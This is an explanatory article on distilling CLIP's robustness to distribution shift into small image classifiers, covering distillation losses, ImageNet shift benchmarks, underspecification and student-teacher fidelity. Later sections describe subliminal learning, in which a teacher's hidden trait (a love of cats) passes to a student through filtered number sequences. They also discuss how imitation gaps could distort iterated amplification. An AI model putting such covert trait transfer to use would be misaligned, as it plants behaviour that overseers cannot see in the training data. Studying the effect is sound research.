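# Distilling out-of-distribution robustness from vision-language models into small students

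## Teachers, students and tests of distribution shift

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It is useful when the larger network would be too slow or expensive to run. In image classification, people have mostly used it to raise a student's accuracy on photographs much like those it trained on. More recently, researchers have asked whether distillation can also teach students to keep recognising objects when the images change in style, setting or source, an ability that a few very large models have and small classifiers mostly lack.

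A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it meets in testing. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, separate three measurements that are easy to confuse. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is accuracy under a shift that nobody designed to fool the model, such as a move from photographs to paintings. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, to cause a mistake. CLIP, the usual teacher in this work, has OOD robustness but can completely lack adversarial robustness. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), one version of CLIP correctly classifies 68.35% of ordinary test photographs, but 0.00% of them after an attack.

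### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-text model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term to keep the coverage broad.

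The model has two parts, which train together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At each training step the encoders process a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original runs) and compute the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i to every text j. N of these similarities belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N to mismatched ones. Training raises the true ones relative to the rest by minimising

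L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm scores how well the model picks the right text for image i from all N texts, and the second scores how well it picks the right image for text i. The model learns the temperature τ along with its other parameters. A smaller τ makes slight differences in similarity count more.

Nothing in this procedure fixes a list of classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text has the embedding most similar to that of the image. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. If u is the image's embedding and v₁ to v_K are the embeddings of the K class texts, the probability of class k is

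p(k) = exp(cos(u, vₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(u, vⱼ)/τ)

A picture of a sports car might have cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to the texts for sports car, garbage truck and carrot. Dividing these by a τ of 0.01, the lowest value the training allowed, gives scores (logits) of 30, 25 and 20. The probabilities are then 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so small differences in similarity produce a near-certain prediction.

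The wording of the class texts has some effect on accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by writing "A photo of a …" in place of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging across 80 such templates. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without training on its labels. This matches the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

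### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its usual form. They observed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong classes carry information. For a picture of a sports car, the teacher's probabilities show something the label does not, which is that the picture is far more like a garbage truck than a carrot. The student therefore trains on all of the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, for each image in a transfer set. The transfer set can be the original training images or a separate collection, and it does not need labels.

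At the teacher's ordinary setting the soft target in the example hardly differs from the label. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all logits by a second temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. (This T is a setting of the distillation, separate from CLIP's learned τ.) With T = 5 the logits 30, 25 and 20 become 6, 5 and 4, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The full loss combines the label and the soft targets:

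L = α · CE(y, q₁) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

Here y is the label, p and q are the teacher's and student's predicted probabilities, and the subscript is the temperature. CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero only when p and q are equal. The original paper uses a cross-entropy in place of the KL term, but the difference does not depend on the student, so training is the same. The factor T² offsets how much the gradients shrink at high temperature. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the label than on the soft targets.

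Suppose one student gives the sports car logits of 10, 5 and 0, and another gives it 10, 0 and 5. Each assigns 0.993 to the correct class, so the label term is 0.007 for both. At T = 5, the KL term is zero for the first student and 0.155 (before the factor T²) for the second, which swaps the logits for the carrot and the garbage truck. At T = 1, the second student's KL term would be only 0.033.

Early results suggested that a student can learn a lot indirectly. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one made 146 without distillation and 74 with it. The large network had trained on digits shifted by a pixel or two, and the student gained some of the benefit without training on shifted digits itself. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected one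 number in its output layer. However, digits are an easy problem, and the unseen threes came from the same collection of handwriting as the other digits. Agreement between student and teacher on one set of images does not by itself show how the student will treat a different kind of image.

### The test sets

Most of the tests of OOD robustness keep ImageNet's classes and change the pictures.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced it as a new test set, collected by following the original process as closely as possible. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of models, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). That paper introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, cartoons and so on) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local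 Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes, to expose networks that rely on colour and texture, which sketches mostly lack.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes, selected from a large labelled pool because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A ResNet-50 therefore scores near zero on it, and that score reflects how the images were chosen as much as it reflects the network.

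The other two sets alter existing ImageNet pictures by computer. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression at increasing levels of severity. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. It is the model's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, expressed as a percentage and averaged over the corruptions. A model that errs on 40% of the foggy images where AlexNet errs on 80% scores 50 for fog. Some papers, such as *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), report average accuracy instead, so whether a higher score is better depends on the paper. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each picture with that of an unrelated artwork but keeps the outlines of objects, so only shape remains a reliable guide to the class.

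In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over weakly or not at all to unmodified images from new sources.

These sets are still in regular use. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, evaluates on V2, R, Sketch, A and C. However, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that scores on these sets are saturating, and that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web images, where blur and compression artefacts are common. They propose six more unusual distortions as a replacement.

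### Effective robustness and the share of the gap closed

If a change in training raises a model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by five points, the model may just be more accurate in general, not more robust. Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on the standard test set against their accuracy under shift. After a logit transformation of both axes, the points fell close to a line, and for ImageNet-V2 the fit was nearly perfect. On ImageNet-V2, each extra point of accuracy on the standard test set even comes with more than one extra point under shift.

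Their remedy is to measure the height above the line. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy under shift, and β(acc₁) the value that the line predicts, then effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

An ordinary model has ρ near zero. In the paper's example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first. Taori and colleagues also ask that a method improve accuracy under shift, which they call relative robustness, because a method could rise above the line merely by making the model worse on clean images.

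ImageNet-A does not follow this pattern. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but above that level, scores rise steeply as clean accuracy improves. A small student that distillation lifts past ResNet-50's clean accuracy can therefore gain a lot on ImageNet-A without being unusually robust.

Zero-shot CLIP sits far above the line. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, and CLIP loses about six. Over seven natural shifts, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. The advantage is easy to lose. When they fitted a new classifier to CLIP's image features on ImageNet's labelled training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy under shift slipped slightly. Retraining the whole encoder can do more damage, as the figures in *The Geometry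 of Robustness* for a mid-sized CLIP (ViT-B/16) show:

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.35 | 61.90 | 48.30 | 77.60 | 50.10 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | 81.30 | 70.60 | 45.10 | 65.60 | 36.60 |

Only ImageNet-V2, the set closest to ImageNet, improved along with clean accuracy.

For distillation a second measure is useful, because the aim is to bring a student up to a particular teacher. The share of the gap closed on one test set is

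(distilled student − same student undistilled) ÷ (teacher − same student undistilled)

In a hypothetical example, a teacher scores 60% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a student scores 24% when trained on labels alone and 33% after distillation. Distillation closes 9 of the 36 points between them, or 25% of the gap. If it also raised the student's ImageNet accuracy from 73% to 75%, and the line predicts sketch accuracy of 24% at 73% and 27% at 75%, then three of the nine points are expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy and the other six are effective robustness.

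The share works equally well for mCE, since both differences change sign. It fails where teacher and student start close together, and it is meaningless where the student is already ahead, as on ImageNet itself. The zero-shot CLIP in the table scores 68.35% on ImageNet, and a plain ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels gets about 77%.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The robustness a student could inherit depends on what makes its teacher robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, the use of language in training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

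To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained a CLIP model on the texts and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same images. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. A second experiment used 15 million images from YFCC, a Flickr collection on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They pre-trained an encoder on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on class labels obtained by simple word matching in the captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Changing the prompts, or using contrastive losses on ImageNet, gave little or no effective robustness.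 Earlier work had found that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. That left the distribution of the images as the main cause. The models in the first experiment were weak (31.5% on ImageNet with full captions), so applying their results to OpenAI's CLIP requires a large extrapolation, but the YFCC experiment supports the same conclusion because robustness remained without language in pre-training.

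Copies of test images in CLIP's web-scale training data seem to explain only a small part of its advantage on ImageNet-Sketch. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then removed the 8.3 million LAION images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image does, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same clean accuracy would score about 14%.

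*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by much the same group, estimated that at least 11 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings, had survived in the pruned collection of 2023. The estimate came from a classifier trained to separate renditions from natural photographs. The group then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost purely photographs and compared it with CLIP trained on a random LAION sample of equal size. On natural test images, the photograph-only model scored 36.88% and the other 37.62%. On renditions, they scored 21.98% and 40.66%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the photograph-only model's rendition score to 40.48%, so another side effect of the filtering is unlikely to explain the gap. The ratio between the two kinds of model also held steady from 4 million to 57 million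 images. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's skill with drawings and paintings comes from having trained on them.

CLIP does generalise somewhat to styles missing from its training data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mixture of styles directly, in much smaller training sets. A CLIP model trained almost only on photographs scored 19.5% on sketches of a chosen set of classes. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, a little over two-fifths of the way to the 44.3% reached by a model that had also trained on sketches of those classes. Adding sketches of unrelated objects instead raised the score to 36.9%. This suggests that a model can partly combine sketches of other things with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog, which would help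 explain why the 2023 pruning did so little harm. On quickdraw images, which are crude doodles, models recognised the classes they had trained on in that style and almost none of the others. Ordinary classifiers also gained from variety, but CLIP stayed consistently ahead, so language may contribute more than Fang and colleagues allowed.

*CLIMP* (2026) reports that a CLIP-style model built on the Mamba architecture beat a standard CLIP on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although the standard model had 167 times as much training data. The paper concludes that architecture can matter more than the amount of data, but Fang and colleagues had already attributed robustness to the variety of the data rather than the amount. The best Mamba model also led the best transformer baseline by only two points across five shift sets. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*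 (2025) followed up the contamination finding by testing CLIP on data further from its training set. On the most extreme datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than leaving CLIP unchanged, so some of the zero-shot advantage remains there too.

By the strictest count of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, renditions make up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection and 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Sketches are therefore common in a CLIP teacher's training data but rare in that of a student trained on ImageNet. The student can learn about sketches only through the teacher's outputs on the images in the transfer set.

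## Why matching a teacher on the training images leaves other inputs open

The loss in plain distillation compares student and teacher on the transfer set and nowhere else. For n transfer images x₁ to xₙ, and leaving aside the temperature and the label term, it is

L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL( t(xᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ) )

where t(x) and f(x) are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the classes for image x. Since the KL divergence is zero wherever the two agree, the loss reaches its minimum of zero for every function that equals the teacher on those n images. The teacher itself is one such function. Another equals the teacher on all n photographs and classifies every sketch as a carrot. Both have the same loss, so minimising it gives no reason to end up with the first. The label term does not help, because the labels belong to the same n images.

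A student's behavior on other inputs still isn't random, because its architecture, starting weights and training procedure all influence which function it learns. They usually lead it to treat similar images alike, but how far this extends beyond the transfer set has to be measured.

A style of image can also be present in the training set and still have very little effect on the average loss. Suppose a student matches the teacher perfectly on all of ImageNet's training images except the 0.4% that are renditions, where the KL divergence is 1. (This would happen if the student gave a probability of 37% to a class the teacher was certain of.) The student's average loss is then only 0.004.

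### A linear example

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers for two classes. Each multiplies the input x by a weight vector w to get a score w·x, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. The student trains by gradient descent on the teacher's probabilities, and the gradient of its loss is

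∇L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w_T·xᵢ) ] xᵢ

Every term is a number times a transfer input. Each training step therefore moves the student's weights along some combination of the transfer inputs (within their span), and the part of the weights perpendicular to the span never changes. Within the span, the weights keep moving until the student's scores equal the teacher's on every transfer input. If P is the projection onto the span and w₀ the starting weights, the student ends at

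w_S = P·w_T + (I − P)·w₀

Phuong and Lampert proved this for w₀ = 0, where only the first term remains. The second term follows from the same fact about the gradient.

Let the first coordinate of an input be a shape cue and the second a texture cue. The teacher has weights w_T = (2, 0), so it uses shape alone. In the transfer set the two cues always agree, and every input is a multiple of (1, 1). A student that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), relying equally on both cues, and training on more multiples of (1, 1) would not change this. Both models output a score of 2 on the input (1, 1), but on (1, −1), where texture contradicts shape, the teacher still outputs 2 and the student outputs 0, which is a probability of one half.

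Adding one input, (1, −1), makes the transfer inputs span both dimensions. The student then recovers (2, 0) exactly and agrees with the teacher on every input, however far from the transfer set. Phuong and Lampert prove that this happens whenever there are at least as many transfer inputs as dimensions, assuming the inputs come from a distribution with a density. That assumption rules out perfectly aligned cues like the ones above.

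Nearly aligned cues satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the student may need very long training to distinguish them. Hinton and colleagues show that at high temperature, distillation amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits. Under a squared loss, if the inputs vary 100 times less along (1, −1) than along (1, 1), the student's error along (1, −1) shrinks 10,000 times more slowly. Training would normally stop long before that error becomes small.

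The starting weights determine the student's error in directions the transfer set does not cover. On an input x, the error is (I − P)(w₀ − w_T)·x. A student that starts at (1, 0), halfway to the teacher, ends at (1.5, 0.5) and outputs 1 on (1, −1), so its error is half that of a student that starts at (0, 0). Starting closer to the teacher helps only if the student is closer in the uncovered direction. The point (1, 1) is also nearer to the teacher than (0, 0) is, but both starting points lead to the same student. A student that starts at (0, 2) uses only texture and already has zero loss, so training does not change it. On (1, −1) it outputs −2, which is the wrong class.

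### What soft targets add

The teacher's probabilities contain far more information than labels do, so they could settle much of what the transfer set seems to leave open. The best evidence is the student that recognised threes without having trained on any. Correcting its output layer reduced its test errors from 206 to 109, and its errors on the 1,010 threes from 133 to 14. Hinton and colleagues chose the size of the correction using the test set. They also trained a student on only sevens and eights, which got 47.3% of the test digits wrong before a similar correction and 13.2% after it.

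The linear example helps explain how soft targets can rule out a student that gets every label right. The teacher's weights stay at (2, 0), and the transfer set is now (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and their negatives. Texture always points to the right class, but its strength varies. A classifier with weights (0, 2), which uses only texture, gets all four labels right but doesn't match all the soft targets. It scores 2 on (1, 1) and 1 on (1, 0.5), while the teacher scores 2 on both. Only the teacher's weights fit all four soft targets.

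If every input is instead a multiple of (1, 1), the texture classifier matches the soft targets as perfectly as it matches the labels. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but not under shift. Soft targets therefore rule out a shortcut only if relying on it would give different probabilities from the teacher's on some of the transfer images, even if the predicted class is always right. Handwritten digits are a favourable case because twos and eights vary a great deal in how much they resemble a three. Photographs of dogs also vary in how clearly they show an outline, but it is much less obvious that this variation is enough to teach a student to recognise a drawn dog.

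Some of the information in soft targets is hard to use in practice. Hinton and colleagues describe one handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another with these probabilities reversed. The difference is informative, but it hardly affects the loss unless the temperature is high. Even at a high temperature, such low logits may be mostly noise, because the teacher's training barely constrains them.

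*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) extended the idea to teachers that had memorised a finite set of input-label pairs. Students trained on the teachers' soft labels for a fraction of the pairs still learned something about the held-out pairs. The linear case suggests a mechanism, since enough soft labels determine the teacher's weights and therefore all its outputs. As with the threes, though, the held-out inputs came from the same collection as the transfer set. These results show that soft targets can teach a student about missing inputs from the same distribution, but they provide much less evidence about a move from photographs to sketches.

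### Models that are equally accurate and behave differently

Real networks show the same ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.4, D = 5 both give a rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But the predicted share of the population infectious at the peak is 30% with the first pair and 15% with the second.

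D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in image classifiers by training 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested the models on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test | Mean accuracy, % | Standard deviation across seeds, points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
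| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The spread was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones, and ImageNet accuracy was at most a weak predictor of which networks would do better. The networks also disagreed with one another more under shift. On average, two networks picked different classes for 16% of ImageNet test images (24.5% within the classes ObjectNet shares) and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since models that are usually wrong can pick many different wrong classes. But disagreement also rose for a larger model that was pre-trained on 300 million images and was 52% accurate on ObjectNet, from 9.4% on the shared ImageNet classes to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

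These networks were trained on labels, so the figures are not direct evidence about distilled students, whose targets are richer. Still, retraining with new seeds seems a poor way to find a robust student, because all 50 networks scored close to 26% on ObjectNet even though they made quite different predictions.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, where the best model for the training distribution has to use a shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors' judgement may rest on information missing from the image, so a model trained on labels predicts them better by using the ink.

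In distillation, however, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which depend only on the image, and a student that copies them exactly has zero loss. If the teacher ignores the ink, a sufficiently large student can reach zero loss without using it. Distilling from a robust teacher can therefore turn a structural failure into an underspecified one, in which the right solution is among those with the lowest loss but training may still find another. Giving the labels some weight in the loss restores part of the incentive to use the ink.

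### Three causes of a gap between student and teacher

A student may differ from its teacher on sketches because the transfer set did not cover them. It may also differ because training failed to find weights that match the teacher, or because the student is too small for any such weights to exist. These causes have different remedies, and a low score on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't show which one is responsible.

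In the linear example, two of the causes, limited capacity and missing data, can produce the same student. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) models a low-capacity student by restricting its weights to a subspace of the teacher's weight space, so it can represent at most the teacher's projection onto that subspace. Suppose a student's two weights must be equal. With (1, 1) and (1, −1) both in the transfer set, the squared loss is lowest at weights (1, 1), the same weights the unrestricted student learned when (1, −1) was missing. But this student differs from the teacher on an input in the transfer set, by 2 on (1, −1), and extra data cannot remove that error.

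The first thing to check is therefore whether the student matches the teacher on the images it trained on.

| Cause | Match on the transfer set | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not covered | Good | Add images of the missing kind with the teacher's outputs, keep the student and its training the same, and test on new images of that kind |
| Optimisation failure | Poor, though a match is possible | Give the student the teacher's architecture, then start it near the teacher's final weights |
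| Too little capacity | Poor, and no weights would match | Enlarge the student and keep the transfer set and training the same |

It can be hard to tell whether a student is too small. Larger networks can be easier to train, so an improvement from enlarging the student does not prove that the smaller one lacked capacity. A student may also be large enough to match the teacher on photographs but too small to match it on both photographs and sketches, and this would show only once the transfer set included sketches.

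### How closely students match in practice

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran several of these experiments. They measured fidelity mainly by agreement, the share of images for which student and teacher pick the same class. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities without labels. In many of the experiments, student and teacher had the same architecture (self-distillation), so a difference in capacity can't explain their disagreement.

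In an easy case, the student copied its teacher closely. The teacher was a LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, trained on only 200 handwritten digits, so its accuracy was about 85%. A student with the same architecture was trained on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwriting. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test digits, so the student had also learned most of the teacher's mistakes.

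The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With a ResNet-56 as both teacher and student, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. Adding these images raised agreement on test images but lowered agreement on the transfer set to 95%. More varied transfer images specify the teacher's function more fully, but they are also harder to match. In the extreme case, where the transfer images were randomly rotated, flipped and recoloured, the student agreed with an identical teacher on only 60% of them.

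With a teacher made of five ResNet-56s, the student agreed with the teacher on 86% of test images under the best augmentation, against 84.5% with ordinary crops and flips. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers to the transfer set lowered both agreement and accuracy. All the test images were ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, so these results don't show whether unrelated transfer images would help under a distribution shift.

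To isolate the effect of optimisation, Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 into a student with the same architecture. Agreement on the transfer set was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mix of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mix, the student still settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Gradient descent therefore failed to find a matching solution from a random start, even though one existed. The linear model has no such threshold, and its error shrinks steadily as the starting weights move towards the teacher's.

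Capacity seemed to matter less. Doubling the student's depth raised its test agreement with a multi-network teacher by two to three points. But these students were at least as large as the teacher's component networks, so the result is weak evidence about a student many times smaller than CLIP.

Stanton and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 student agreed with its ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5% of ImageNet test images. Two models can agree often simply because both are usually right, so in their CIFAR-100 experiments the group also trained students on an unrelated teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on labels, changing only the seed, and these models agreed with one another on 84% of ImageNet images. The two groups used different training recipes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests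 that distillation added very little agreement.

Low fidelity does not always hurt the student. The ImageNet student scored 75.3%, above its teacher's 74.8%, while a perfect copy would only have matched the teacher. When the teacher was a group of networks and much more accurate than the student, students that agreed with it more were generally more accurate. CLIP on sketches resembles this second case, because CLIP is much more accurate there than the student.

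Newer results are also mixed. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), student-teacher agreement never reached 100% but correlated strongly with the gains from distillation on small datasets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on some arithmetic tasks.

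### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the linear formula, the starting weights determine whatever the transfer set leaves open. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which starting weights have a large effect in neural networks. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student begin with identical random weights. The teacher trains to classify digits with the ten outputs, and the student then trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student classified over 50% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

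In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times with images of random noise as the transfer set. Accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), the student reached 75.2% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not.

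Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about a single small training step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, θ_T the teacher's final weights, and J the matrix of derivatives of the spare outputs with respect to the weights. If the teacher has not moved far, its spare outputs differ from the student's by about J(θ_T − θ₀). A gradient step of size η on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

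Δθ = η JᵀJ (θ_T − θ₀)

The inner product of this step with θ_T − θ₀ is η‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖², which cannot be negative. So to first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the images are. If the teacher took just one gradient step on the digits, θ_T − θ₀ is also the direction that lowers the error on digits, so the student's error on digits falls too. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their derivatives no longer correspond and the guarantee doesn't hold.

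Kitkana and Arora found that the effect was weak but persistent. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When they removed that component from each update, accuracy on digits dropped from 55% to 10.1%, while the match to the teacher on the noise images improved exactly as before, as far as the curves show. This is direct evidence for the underdetermination argument, because the two groups of students matched the teacher equally well on the noise images but differed widely in their accuracy on digits.

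In the better-known language-model version, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output containing anything besides numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. When Li and colleagues tried this with a seven-billion-parameter model, the student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

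Researchers dispute how much this depends on shared weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small language models on such numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

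When the students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include animal names, and removing the names from the loss sharply reduced the effect in related experiments. So some of this transfer is probably ordinary learning from soft targets.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through a small low-rank addition to its weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce it in a small model by training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The effect is still fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of responses before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in 50.4% of responses with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without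 that prompt.

None of this helps much when distilling CLIP into a small student. The student usually has a different architecture, so it cannot share the teacher's starting weights, although its own starting weights can still affect the result. Even sharing starting weights may not be enough in ordinary distillation. When Stanton and colleagues gave a ResNet-20 student its teacher's initial weights, the two networks agreed on 77.1% of test inputs, compared with 77.2% when the student started from random weights. This is probably because long training moves both networks too far for the one-step argument to hold.

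### Repeated imitation in iterated amplification

The same gap matters for iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant called imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with help from a model M, and M then trains to imitate their joint answers. The process repeats with the person using the new M. Each round is a form of distillation, with a slow, supervised system as the teacher. Training fixes M's answers only on the questions it includes, so M may answer other kinds of question differently from the slower system, even if that system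 would answer them well. Because the next teacher contains M, these differences can also distort the answers that M imitates in the next round. The overview describes a version in which the person and model together also inspect M during training, which could catch such differences if the inspection covers the inputs where they occur.

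## CLIP distilled on ImageNet, with and without adversarial images

The simplest way to test whether a small classifier can pick up CLIP's robustness is to distil CLIP on ImageNet's training images and then test the student on other kinds of images, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2023. They then tried to improve on the result with discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), which adds altered copies of the training images to the transfer set. They were partly motivated by a conjecture that larger models do not make better teachers, and they also compared CLIP with other teachers.

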